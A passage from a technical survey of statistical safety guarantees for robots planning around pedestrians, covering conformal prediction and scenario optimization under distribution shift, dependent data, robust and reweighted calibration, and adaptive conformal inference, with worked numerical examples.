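### People who respond to the robot

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, write a pedestrian's motion as

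Yₜ₊₁ = f_Y(Yₜ, xₜ, uₜ, νₜ),

where xₜ and uₜ are the robot's state and input, and νₜ is a random term for the pedestrian's intentions. A new controller changes xₜ and uₜ, and with them the distribution of the pedestrian's path. For example, people who cross in front of a slow car may wait if the car accelerates. The conformal rank step then fails even if the predictor and the starting positions are the same as before.

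Collecting new recordings does not fix this, because the new radius computed from them changes the car's plan, which changes the pedestrian's behavior again. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem.

The same problem arises in scenario programs, as Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, explain. Let P_θ be the distribution of pedestrian walks when the robot follows plan θ. The engineer records N walks under an old plan θ₀ and uses them to compute a new plan θ*. The standard theorem then bounds

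P_θ₀( f(θ*, δ) > 0 ),

the risk of the new plan if people behaved as they did around the old one. The robot needs a bound on P_θ*( f(θ*, δ) > 0 ), the risk when people respond to the new plan.

To connect the two, Zhu and Han assume that people's behavior changes gradually with the plan. For any fixed plan, the probability of satisfying the constraint differs between P_θ and P_θ′ by at most L‖θ − θ′‖. The actual risk is then at most ε + L‖θ* − θ₀‖. For a robot that holds a single speed, with L = 0.1 per metre per second, going 0.3 metres per second faster could add three percentage points to the risk. If the new plan equals the old one, the extra term vanishes and the plan is optimal for the behavior it produces, which Zhu and Han call a performative solution. In practice, nobody knows L in advance, and estimating it requires runs with several different plans.

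### Changes from outside

The environment can also change for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as snow or a new school beside the square. If the change comes after the recordings, it affects the proofs in the same way as a new controller. If it begins during them, the recorded walks also differ in distribution from one another. The scenario proof then has a false step too, since some groups of d walks are more likely than others to determine the plan.

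Shukla, Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Chance Constrained Optimization in Dynamic Environment*, analyze the case where each scenario comes from its own distribution. They judge the plan by its violation probability under the next scenario's distribution. Their motivating example is a power system, where renewable generation has increased uncertainty and better forecasts have reduced it.

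Barber and colleagues show the effect on conformal prediction with records of electricity use in Australia. Coverage fell far below the 90% target for a substantial period. Coverage can also rise above the target if errors become less variable. An engineer cannot predict which will happen without knowing more about the change.

### Predictors retrained on their own results

If a robot's manufacturer adds every new walk to the training set, retrains the predictor and calibrates it on the same walks, the recorded errors are not exchangeable with the next one, because the predictor was fitted to the recorded walks but not to the next walk. For a linear predictor with 50 coefficients, fitted to 500 walks with normally distributed errors, a nominal 5% failure rate becomes about 8%. In a scenario program built from forecast errors, the samples are also not independent, because every error depends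 on all the training walks.

Barber and colleagues list symmetric training, alongside exchangeable data, as an assumption of conformal prediction. Symmetric training means that the fitted model does not depend on the order of the data. Full conformal prediction violates this assumption if the training procedure gives recent walks more weight. Split conformal prediction avoids the problem as long as the training data are separate from the calibration data.

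However, separate calibration data do not remove the robot's influence. Suppose the predictor wrongly forecasts that people will step out of a doorway, so the robot keeps away from it. The new recordings will contain few encounters near the doorway, so retraining has little data to correct the error and calibration is unlikely to reveal it. The error may matter only when a later controller takes a different route. After each retraining, the engineer therefore needs new calibration episodes with the new predictor guiding the robot.

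### When feedback is harmless

Feedback does not break independence or exchangeability if the controller cannot affect the errors the engineer calibrated. Lindemann and colleagues rely on this in their MPC theorems, where they assume that pedestrians do not react to the robot. The forecast must not depend on the robot's actions either. If the predictor takes the robot's position as an input, or a camera on the robot tracks distant people less accurately, the controller still affects the forecast errors.

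Feedback is also harmless if the engineer records whole episodes under exactly the controller that will operate. The robot and the pedestrians may influence one another throughout an episode. The episodes are still i.i.d., and each supplies one score, as long as they are independent and start in the same range of conditions, and people do not change their behavior between episodes as they get used to the robot.

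The safety margin is part of the controller being tested. Suppose the robot completes 90 episodes with a margin of 0.8 metres for forecast errors, and no error exceeds 0.8 metres. The engineer can then claim, with 99% confidence, that the risk of a larger error is at most 5% per episode. Even if the largest error was only 0.5 metres, that does not justify reducing the margin to match, because the robot would then pass closer to people, and the 90 episodes do not show how they would respond.

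### How far a shift can raise the risk

A simple bound applies to any change between sampling and operation, whatever caused it. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.

Let P be the distribution of the data and Q the distribution of the new mission, which is independent of the data.

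For a scenario program, "the new outcome violates the plan θ*" is an event, so its probability under Q is at most V(θ*) + TV(P, Q), where V(θ*) is the violation probability under P. With probability at least 1 − β over the samples, V(θ*) is at most ε, and the risk in operation is then at most

ε + TV(P, Q).

In conformal prediction, once the calibration data fix the threshold C, the probability that a new score exceeds C under Q is at most its probability under P plus TV(P, Q). Averaging over calibration sets gives the same bound, ε + TV(P, Q), for the marginal guarantee. If people respond to the plan, Q depends on it, and the engineer must use the largest TV(P, Q) over all plans the solver might return.

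In the earlier example, the forecast errors are normally distributed with a 95% radius of 0.49 metres. If a new controller makes every error 10% larger, the total variation distance between the old and new scores is 7.0%. The upper bound on the failure probability is then 12.0%, while the actual probability is 8.4%.

Barber and colleagues point out that comparing scores instead of complete recordings can make the bound much tighter. For example, new paving might change every camera image of the square, bringing the distance between recordings close to 1, without affecting how well the predictor forecasts people's movements.

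Their own theorem also covers data with dependence or gradual drift. It bounds the loss of coverage by

(1/(N + 1)) Σ TV( R, R⁽ⁱ⁾ ), summed over i = 1, …, N,

where R is the list of all N + 1 scores in order, and R⁽ⁱ⁾ is the same list after the new case and the i-th calibration case have swapped places. If the cases are independent, each term is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the i-th case and the new one. When all the calibration data come from a single distribution, the theorem therefore allows up to about twice the loss in the direct proof.

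With gradual drift, more calibration data can weaken this guarantee. If the distribution changes by 0.01% in total variation from each walk to the next, the bound on lost coverage is one percentage point for 99 calibration walks and ten for 1,000. Giving older walks less weight can reduce the loss.

Total variation is less useful for a scenario program under the same drift. If all 643 walks were replaced with draws from the newest distribution, the bound on the increase in the chance of an unlucky sample would be the sum of the walks' total variation distances from that distribution. This sum is more than 20, and a probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless. Shukla and colleagues instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far outcomes must move to turn one distribution into another. If every forecast error grew from exactly 40 centimetres to exactly 41, the total variation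 distance would be 1, but the Wasserstein distance would be only one centimetre, and a slightly wider margin would restore safety.

### How small changes accumulate

A change that is negligible at one step can matter over a mission. Suppose a new controller changes the distribution of the pedestrian's next position, given the same history, by at most 0.5% in total variation at each of 20 steps.

To bound the effect on the whole mission, we can simulate the old and new missions side by side. If two distributions are 0.5% apart, we can draw from both together so that the results agree 99.5% of the time. So if the two missions have been identical so far, they stay identical at the next step with probability at least 99.5%. They stay identical for all 20 steps with probability at least 0.995²⁰, or about 90.5%. The distributions of the complete paths are therefore at most about 9.5% apart, and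 a certified risk of 5% could rise to about 14.5%.

The actual risk can come close to this limit. Suppose the new controller startles the pedestrian with probability 0.5% at each step, which never happened in the calibration data and always leads to a failure. The probability that the pedestrian is never startled is then 0.905, so a risk that is otherwise 5% becomes 1 − 0.905 × 0.95, or 14.1%. Over 50 steps, the same change per step could raise the risk by as much as 22 percentage points.

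To keep the addition to one percentage point over 20 steps, the change at each step must be at most about 0.05%. Tests are unlikely to reveal such a small change, because an event with that probability has a 61% chance of never occurring in 1,000 independent steps.

### Dependent samples

Sometimes the engineer has only one long recording divided into clips, such as a day of video from above the square. Neighbouring clips resemble each other, while clips recorded hours apart may be almost independent. Mixing conditions describe how quickly this dependence fades as the time between clips grows.

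*Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method with Dependent Data* (2024) gives the standard definitions. A sequence is stationary if the distribution of any stretch of it does not depend on when the stretch begins. The β-mixing coefficient b(k) is the largest change that knowing the past makes to the probability of an event at least k clips later, averaged over possible pasts. The sequence is β-mixing if b(k) tends to zero as k grows. This β is unrelated to the confidence parameter β.

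The engineer can now keep every a-th clip, n clips in total, and treat them as independent. Their joint distribution differs from that of n independent clips by at most (n − 1)·b(a) in total variation. "The sample leads to a plan with a violation probability above ε" is an event, so for a convex program with d variables,

P( V(θ*) > ε ) ≤ Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ + (n − 1)·b(a), with the sum over i = 0, …, d − 1.

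The effective sample size is n, although the recording contains about n·a clips. For the passage robot with ε = 5%, the table gives the recording length that keeps each of the two terms below a chosen limit, assuming b(k) = 0.9ᵏ.

| Limit on each term | Clips used | Spacing | Length of recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 371 | 100 | 37,001 clips |
| 10⁻⁶ | 643 | 193 | 123,907 clips |

With independent samples, going from 1% to 10⁻⁶ requires only 73% more data. Here it requires more than three times as much, because the clips must also be further apart. The calculation depends on b(k), which the engineer usually does not know.

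Bounds for dependent data typically worsen in proportion to the mixing time, which is roughly how long a process takes to become nearly independent of its past. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* shows that some models fitted by least squares can avoid this, but its result covers a predictor's average squared error, not a plan's violation probability. No scenario bound that depends only on N, d and β can hold for every stationary sequence, because 643 copies of one randomly chosen walk form a stationary sequence with only one independent sample.

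Split conformal prediction also tolerates some dependence. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves that its coverage stays approximately correct for stationary β-mixing data. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) examines why the method works well on such data and reports an earlier bound on the loss of coverage, of order √(t/N) for a mixing time t. With t = 10 and N = 1,000, the bound is ten percentage points times a constant. For Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one, *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (2024) also bounds the loss in terms of how quickly the chain mixes.

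Dependence also makes measured coverage vary more from run to run. Suppose a region misses 5% of the time, and misses k steps apart have a correlation of 0.9ᵏ. Over 1,000 steps, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for independent steps. The run therefore measures coverage about as precisely as 53 independent steps would. A result of 91% would be strong evidence of a fault if the steps were independent, but here it is within the normal range.

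Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) provide a way to make this judgment in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*. They prove that the coverage measured in a long run is approximately normally distributed if the dependence is suitably limited. They do not assume mixing conditions, which are hard to verify and can fail even for simple processes with short memories. If the dependence fades very slowly, the measured coverage may not be normally distributed even in a long run.

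The β-mixing results assume a stationary process, so they suit a fixed controller in a stable environment. A new controller or a retrained predictor can change the distribution, and a longer recording from before the change does not correct for that.

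## Widening or reweighting the bound for a known or limited shift

An engineer who expects the distribution to change can correct the bound before the robot sets off, either by widening it to cover every distribution within a stated distance of the original distribution or by giving more weight to the calibration cases that will be common in operation. Both corrections require information about the shift beyond what the calibration walks contain.

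### Guarding against every distribution within a distance

Robust conformal prediction assumes that the distance between the distributions of the calibration scores and the operating scores is at most γ. If this is the total variation distance, the shift adds at most γ to the failure probability, as in the previous section. The engineer therefore calibrates at ε − γ to keep the failure probability in operation at most ε.

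For ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.03, the engineer calibrates at 0.02, which raises the smallest sample that gives a finite radius from 19 walks to 0.98/0.02 = 49. The table shows how this requirement grows with γ. The radii assume plenty of data and the normally distributed errors used earlier.

| Distance γ | Calibrate at | Smallest N, marginal | Smallest N, β = 1% | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 19 | 90 | 0.49 m |
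| 0.01 | 4% | 24 | 113 | 0.51 m |
| 0.03 | 2% | 49 | 228 | 0.56 m |
| 0.04 | 1% | 99 | 459 | 0.61 m |
| 0.05 or more | – | none | none | infinite |

More data doesn't help once γ reaches ε. A distribution that matches the old one 95% of the time, and otherwise puts the pedestrian 100 metres from the forecast, is within a distance of 0.05 of the old one. These outliers alone account for the whole 5% of allowed violations, and the calibration data doesn't limit how far away they could be.

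Most real shifts are less harmful than the worst case this correction guards against. In the earlier example where every error grows by 10%, the total variation distance is 7.0%, so the correction gives no finite region at ε = 5%, even though widening the radius from 0.49 to 0.54 metres would be enough.

### Choosing a distance that fits the shift

Cauchois and colleagues introduced robust conformal prediction with a different family of distances. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the density ratio between the new distribution Q and the old distribution P:

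D(Q‖P) = ∫ f( q(z)/p(z) ) p(z) dz, with f(1) = 0.

Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(t) = ½(t − 1)² gives a chi-square divergence. This chi-square divergence equals half the amount by which the average squared density ratio exceeds one.

To find the worst case, let a be the probability of a miss under P and b the probability under Q. Reducing each outcome to "hit" or "miss" cannot increase the divergence, so

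a f(b/a) + (1 − a) f((1 − b)/(1 − a)) ≤ γ.

The largest b that satisfies this inequality is the worst failure probability in operation. For the chi-square divergence it is

b = a + √( 2γa(1 − a) ).

The engineer calibrates at the level a for which b = ε. This level depends on f, γ and ε but not on the error distribution, and for other choices of f it can be found by binary search. With γ = 0.05 and ε = 5%, the engineer calibrates at 1.35% and needs at least 74 walks for a finite region. A finite region is still possible with γ = 0.5, but it requires at least 438 walks.

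A limit on the chi-square divergence always allows a finite region, because the divergence is infinite when Q can produce outcomes that P cannot. It therefore suits shifts that change only how often familiar behavior occurs, such as more people hurrying. Total variation also covers rare events that never occurred during calibration, but their full probability counts against ε. The theorem of Cauchois and colleagues excludes total variation because it requires f to grow faster than linearly, but the direct argument above doesn't need that condition. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) and *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) both give the total variation formula. They limit the shift between distributions of complete trajectories, which also limits the shift between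 score distributions.

A Wasserstein distance suits a shift in which every error grows a little. Its strictest version, the ∞-Wasserstein distance, is the largest change in any error when the two distributions are matched as closely as possible. If no error grows by more than s metres, adding s to the radius restores the guarantee. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which Aolaritei and colleagues applied to conformal prediction in 2025, also allows a share γ of the errors to change by any amount. The engineer then calibrates at roughly ε − γ and adds s to the radius.

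In the example where every error grows by 10%, errors up to 0.7 metres grow by at most 7 centimetres, and only 0.2% of errors exceed 0.7 metres. Calibrating at 4.8% and adding 7 centimetres gives a radius of 0.56 metres, close to the 0.54 metres required.

### Where the distance comes from

Cauchois and colleagues estimate a plausible distance from the variation in the calibration data. In one version, they use half the data to find the direction in the input space along which errors grow fastest. With the other half, they choose a threshold that reaches the target coverage even in the worst group along that direction, considering only groups that contain at least a set share of cases. They then convert this threshold into a distance. If the robot's errors grow with crowding, the threshold might reach the target coverage on the most crowded tenth of walks, and so would still reach it if every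 future walk resembled those. It would not account for snow if all the recordings come from summer. They call the method well motivated but heuristic.

Checking the distance requires data from the new environment. For a radius, the engineer only needs the gap between the two cumulative distributions of the errors. Even if the old distribution is known exactly, measuring this gap to within one percentage point with 99% confidence takes about 26,500 new walks by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With only 90 new walks, the engineer could discard the old data and calibrate a 5% region from scratch at the same confidence. The robust correction is therefore most useful before new data are available, when the engineer cannot check γ.

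### Reachable sets for a system that differs from its simulator

In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) apply the total variation correction to the gap between a simulator and the real system. They train a neural network on simulated trajectories and compute a set that contains every trajectory the network can output from the allowed starting states. They then measure the network's errors on other simulated trajectories, with one score per trajectory, and enlarge the set by the robust threshold.

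Their tests simulated a quadcopter with 12 state variables for 100 time steps and an unstable oscillator for 50. Each test used 10,000 simulated trajectories for calibration, and the "real" system was a simulation with more noise. The table shows how often the error stayed below the threshold in the noisier system.

| System and noise variance | Assumed limit γ | Measured distance | Guaranteed coverage | Coverage with correction | Coverage without |
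|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, × 1.8 | 0.150 | 0.145 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter, × 2.2 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Oscillator, × 1.9 | 0.225 | 0.209 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

The correction kept coverage above the guaranteed level in all three tests, and without it coverage fell below that level. But the guarantees are weak for a safety application, and at these distances no 95% guarantee was possible. The correction also allowed for a much larger loss of coverage than the noise caused. In the oscillator test, the threshold had 99.5% coverage in the original simulator, so the shift reduced coverage by 3.6 percentage points, while the correction allowed for a reduction of 22.5. Extra noise makes both moderate and large errors more common, and total variation counts both changes.

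For the quadcopter, the final sets contained all 10,000 test trajectories with or without the correction, because computing the network's possible outputs had already made the sets larger than necessary. For the oscillator, the uncorrected set contained only 56.5% of test trajectories.

Hashemi and colleagues fixed γ in advance, built noisier systems to fit within it, and confirmed the distance by comparing 300,000 trajectories from each system. This is a sound way to test the theorem, but an engineer with 300,000 real trajectories would calibrate on those instead. With an actual simulator, the engineer still has to choose γ by judging how realistic the simulator is.

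### Planning with generated forecast errors

A smaller distance requires a smaller correction, so *When Environments Shift* first makes the calibration data more like data from the new environment. The method assumes that an observable quantity, such as traffic density, captures how environments differ. The designers train a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate forecast errors for any value of this quantity. During operation, the robot measures the quantity, generates matching errors, calibrates its regions on them and uses the regions in MPC. The robust correction then has to cover only the difference between the generated and real errors.

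The experiment simulated a robot in a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles and a 90% target. Ten test environments shifted the obstacles' goals progressively sideways and raised their speeds slightly. The observable quantity was the obstacles' average sideways speed over a short initial period. The diffusion model trained on five of the environments, and the other five were new to it, although four of them lay between environments it had seen. The study compared four ways of setting the regions:

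- calibration data from one fixed environment, with no correction
- generated errors, with no correction
- generated errors, with a distance estimated from test data
- generated errors, with a distance derived from the diffusion model's measured training error

Both corrected versions reached 90% coverage and near-perfect safety in all ten environments. With a single plan made at departure, using the fixed calibration data led to frequent safety violations, and using the uncorrected generated errors led to some. Replanning reduced collisions even where coverage was poor, so a low collision rate in this test is weak evidence that the regions were valid.

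Solving the MPC problem took 42 milliseconds per step, and the total time, including generating 500 to 1,000 errors, stayed below half a second. The simulated robot acts every eighth of a second, so it might have to reuse one set of errors over several steps.

Both ways of finding the distance need some data from the environment in question. For an environment without data, the method pools data from the most similar environments that have some. This assumes that forecast errors change smoothly with the measured quantity and that nothing else important has changed.

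The proof for the derived distance also has a gap. The formula limits the 2-Wasserstein distance, a root-mean-square change, but the experiment uses that limit as if it applied to every error. A root-mean-square change of 2 centimetres would allow 1% of errors to grow by 20 centimetres. The limit can still give a valid correction, because at most 4% of errors can change by more than five times the root-mean-square value. For a 10% target, the engineer could therefore calibrate at 6% and add 10 centimetres instead of 2. The formula also concerns one forecast error at a time, while the score is the largest of many and depends on their joint distribution. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the good coverage in the experiment, which is evidence for the method in those ten environments.

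### Reweighting the calibration cases

Sometimes the engineer knows what has changed. The faster controller in the earlier example raised the share of sharp turns from 2% to 20% of steps, so each recorded sharp turn should get ten times its original weight.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a guarantee. Let x be the predictor's input and w(x) = q(x)/p(x) the ratio of its operating density to its calibration density. For a new input x, the threshold C(x) is the smallest r for which

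Σ w(xᵢ) over all i with Rᵢ ≤ r is at least (1 − ε)( w(x₁) + … + w(x_N) + w(x) ).

With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal rule. The proof replaces the assumption that every rank is equally likely with a weighted one. Given the N + 1 cases without their order, case i is the new one with probability proportional to w(xᵢ), because the joint density of the data contains this ratio only for the new case. The new score is therefore a weighted random draw from the N + 1 scores, and the weighted quantile covers it with probability at least 1 − ε.

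Weighting restores the 95% average over the faster controller's steps, but it needs more data. A sharp turn has weight 10, and the region is infinite if the new case's weight exceeds 5% of the total. Because the weights average about one over the calibration data, a finite region during a sharp turn requires about 190 calibration cases instead of 19. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

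(Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)²,

which is about 377 for 1,000 cases here.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise, with a 90% target and an artificial shift in two of the five inputs. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, and the weighted version covered 90.8%. Weighting made coverage vary more from split to split, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size.

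That version used the true weights. With estimated weights, average coverage was 91.0%. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish operating inputs from calibration inputs and used its estimated odds as the weights. This requires inputs from the new environment but no outcomes, so a robot could collect them before anyone has measured its forecast errors there. The estimated weights can be inaccurate where the two sets of inputs barely overlap. One of the classifiers, a random forest, sometimes assigned a probability of 1 to an input being from the new environment, which made its weight infinite, so the researchers capped the probabilities.

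The theorem assumes pure covariate shift, which cannot be tested with unlabelled inputs. If the faster controller also overheats the motors, and temperature is not among the inputs, the same sharp turn will produce different errors and the weights will not correct for them. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a similar weighting for the reverse case, in which outcomes change in frequency but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) separates the change in inputs from the change in outcomes given those inputs, instead of guarding against the worst joint change. An engineer can then reweight for the first, which data can reveal, and use a worst-case distance only for the second.

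The operating distribution must also be fixed before the calibration data are drawn, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes. MPC can break this condition because the robot's route depends on the calibrated radius.

### Why weights fail over long trajectories

If the shift affects every step of a mission, the weight of a whole trajectory is the product of its ratios at each step. Suppose the squared ratio averages 1.1 at every step, whatever happened before. This would be the case if the robot's speed commands were normally distributed and the new controller raised their mean by about 0.31 standard deviations. Over 50 steps, the average squared weight grows to 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. The effective size of a sample of 1,000 trajectories is then about

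1,000/117 ≈ 8.5.

A few trajectories that resemble the new controller's carry nearly all the weight, and the threshold is often infinite. For 20 steps, the effective sample size would still be about 149.

Switching to the chi-square correction doesn't solve the problem. Subtracting one from the average squared ratio and halving the result now gives about 58, so the engineer would have to calibrate at roughly 0.002%, which takes at least 46,600 trajectories. The distance between the scores may be much smaller than the distance between complete trajectories, but the engineer would need evidence for that.

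The weights remain manageable if the shift has a simple cause. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that if a low-dimensional variable drives the whole change, that variable's likelihood ratio can serve as the weight. Suppose it rained during 10% of the calibration missions and will rain during 30% of future ones, and that missions in the same weather are otherwise unchanged. The weights are then 3 for rain and 0.78 for dry weather, and 1,000 missions have an effective sample size of about 692, however long they last. If only the controller changes, an engineer may be able to calculate the shift from the old and new policies, as a later section discusses.

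### Scenario programs for a set of distributions

A scenario program can use the same total variation correction. To allow for a distance of 0.03 at ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁶, the engineer solves the passage robot's ten-variable program with ε = 2% instead, which raises the number of walks required from 643 to 1,624.

Madhusudanarao and Singh (2024), in *On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems*, assume instead that the true density is everywhere at most κ times the density that generated the samples. Any plan's violation probability can then grow at most κ-fold, so solving the program at ε/κ is enough. For κ = 2, the passage robot needs 1,297 walks.

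The paper's own proof is less direct. It calculates how many samples are needed for enough to remain after rejection sampling, which discards some draws so that the rest follow the true distribution. The simplest formula requires at least 2κ times the original number of samples, or about 2,640 for the robot, and a good choice of a free parameter reduces this to about 1,530. The program, however, keeps all the samples. This is harmless in the version that certifies every feasible plan, because extra constraints only remove plans. In the scenario version, extra samples can change the optimal plan, so the same reasoning doesn't certify it. The argument based on ε/κ avoids this problem.

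With a simulator, the engineer can choose a sampling distribution that makes κ small. Suppose there are several candidate models of pedestrians and one of them is correct. Madhusudanarao and Singh prove, for finitely many outcomes, that κ is smallest when the engineer samples each outcome in proportion to the highest probability any model gives it. For two models, the resulting κ is one plus their total variation distance. If that distance is 0.3, about 840 samples are enough whichever model is correct, compared with 643 for a single known model.

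An earlier method by Erdoğan and Iyengar covers outcomes that move slightly. It uses the Prohorov metric, a relative of the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, and requires the plan to be safe for every outcome within a small distance of each sample. Madhusudanarao and Singh object that this creates infinitely many constraints and is intractable in general. The constraints are easy to handle in the passage, because protecting against walks that differ by up to 3 centimetres at each step only requires staying 3 centimetres further back. If up to 3% of walks may differ by more, the engineer again solves the program at 2%.

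The ratio κ is at least as hard to verify as a distance. Operating data cannot confirm κ = 2, because the limit must hold for every possible outcome, including dangerous ones too rare to appear in either the samples or the operating data. The data can only disprove it, for example by showing that running is five times as common as it was in the samples.

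## Adjusting the prediction regions during operation

A robot that observes where people went can correct its prediction regions as it drives, without knowing how the distribution will change. The resulting guarantee holds for any sequence of errors, including errors the robot causes, but it limits only the average miss rate over a long period.

### The update rule and its bound

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed level ε in the conformal rule with a working level εₜ, so the radius at step t is the 1 − εₜ quantile of past errors. Let mₜ be 1 if the pedestrian ends up outside the region (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a hit). After each step,

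εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − mₜ),

where ε is the target miss rate and γ is now a step size, not a distance between distributions. This is adaptive conformal inference (ACI). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.045, which widens the next region, and a hit raises it by 0.005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss.

If the level falls below zero, the region becomes infinite, so the next step must be a hit, which raises the level again. If the level rises above one, the region becomes empty, so the next step must be a miss, which lowers it. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

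Adding up the updates over T steps with M misses gives ε_{T+1} − ε₁ = γ(εT − M), or

M/T − ε = (ε₁ − ε_{T+1})/(γT).

Since ε_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the gap between the actual miss rate and the target is at most

( max(ε₁, 1 − ε₁) + γ )/(γT).

With ε₁ = 0.1, the gap is at most 0.95/(0.05 × 200) = 0.095 after 200 steps and 0.0095 after 2,000. The proof requires no assumption about the data because it uses only the sequence of hits and misses.

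Most of that gap allows for too few misses, which do no harm. The limit on too many is much tighter:

M ≤ εT + ε₁/γ + 1.

In the example, the robot can exceed its allowance by at most three misses, or 1.5 percentage points after 200 steps.

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on forecasts of stock market volatility, with a 90% coverage target. With a fixed level, the regions failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. With ACI, coverage over two-year windows varied no more than it would have if misses had occurred independently at a 10% rate.

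### Choosing the step size

A larger γ makes the regions adapt faster and tightens the bound on excess misses, but makes the regions less stable. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, the bound allows 21 excess misses. With γ = 0.2 it allows only one, but a single miss takes the level from 0.1 to −0.08, and the region stays infinite for the next four steps.

Good average coverage is weak evidence that the regions are useful, since a mixture of infinite and empty regions can achieve it too. Gibbs and Candès show that the step size γ should be larger when the ideal level changes faster, but an engineer rarely knows the rate of change in advance. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), runs several step sizes in parallel and gives more weight to those that have worked well.

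### Forecasts that the robot can check only later

MPC needs regions for several steps ahead, and the robot can't score a ten-step forecast until ten steps later. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) keeps a separate level for each number of steps ahead, τ = 1, …, H. At time t, the robot compares the pedestrian's position with the forecasts it made one to H steps earlier, updates the H levels and computes new radii. The planner uses these radii in the same tightened constraints as before.

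The theorem covers only the one-step regions. As in the closed-loop theorem for fixed regions, these are enough for safety if the planning problem always has a solution. Unlike that theorem, this one allows the pedestrians to react to the robot, but it bounds only the average probability of a violation over time.

For longer forecasts, the method compares each error with the latest radius rather than the one the planner used when it made the forecast. *CoCoNav* stores the earlier radius and compares the error with that instead. Even then, delay weakens the guarantee, because misses from earlier forecasts can keep arriving after the region has become infinite. If ACI uses stored radii, a delay of τ steps raises the limit on excess misses from ε₁/γ + 1 to ε₁/γ + τ, or from three to 12 for ten-step forecasts in the running example. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*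 (2026) also finds that the constants in its bound grow linearly with the delay.

*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) covers a whole planning horizon by using as many thresholds as the horizon has steps and updating them in turn. Each threshold bounds the model error accumulated over one full horizon, and the robot updates it when that horizon ends. The long-run guarantee then applies to complete planning horizons. It requires recursive feasibility and a known limit on how fast the disturbance can change.

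In one simulation, a quadcopter flew through a narrow gap in changing wind, using a neural network that kept learning the aerodynamics. The bound held 98.77% of the time, against a target of 90%. When a disturbance observer, a standard way of estimating outside forces, replaced the network, the bound held only 50% of the time and the quadcopter hit an obstacle. When the network stopped learning, the bound still held 94.0% of the time but became too wide for the quadcopter to pass through the gap. The task lasted five seconds, or 100 control steps, so each of the ten thresholds was updated at most ten times, too few for a long-run average to explain the result.

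Other methods choose the thresholds jointly instead of updating each one separately. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes one called O²CP, which bases the choice on an estimate of how errors at different steps are related. It keeps the long-run guarantee of the underlying method.

### When the regions leave no plan

Dixit and colleagues simulated a drone dodging a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 runs for each target ε. At ε = 5%, their adaptive planner found a solution in 80.9% of runs, compared with 97.6% for a Gaussian planner based on a Kalman filter. At ε = 2.5%, the figures were 83.8% and 97.1%. When the adaptive planner found a solution, the drone avoided the frisbee in at least 99.2% of runs, and at ε = 5% it passed about a third closer to the frisbee than with the Gaussian planner. But the theorem assumes that a solution always exists, so it does not cover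 the 16% to 19% of runs in which the adaptive planner found none. Dixit and colleagues attribute these failures to sudden changes in region size when γ is too large.

To avoid infinite regions, they limit the radius to the largest physically possible error and keep the level between 0 and 1. The limit on the radius is harmless, but the limit on the level invalidates the proof. In the running example, without the limit on the level, a miss at level 0.005 would lower the level to −0.04, and the region would then stay infinite for eight steps. With the limit, the level stops at zero and one hit restores it to 0.005. If the errors kept growing slowly, the robot could miss at every other step.

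CoCoNav makes the loss of feasibility part of the bound. Its planner treats the regions as soft constraints, so it always returns a plan, and a separate check then tests the plan against the regions. If the plan fails, the robot tries a set of holding, slowing and braking maneuvers, and brakes if none of them passes. The share of steps with too little clearance is at most

ε + r_T + the share of steps with an untracked pedestrian or no action that passes the check.

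During operation, the engineer can count the steps at which the robot had no safe action, but not the pedestrians it failed to notice. The term r_T shrinks only in proportion to 1/log T. If the saturation constant in its formula is 1, r_T is still 0.17 after 10,000 steps.

### Adjusting the controller's caution

ACI widens the region after any miss, even if the pedestrian was on the far side of the square. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust the controller directly instead. Let λₜ measure how aggressively the robot drives, and let the loss ℓₜ, between 0 and 1, measure how badly step t went. The update has the same form as ACI:

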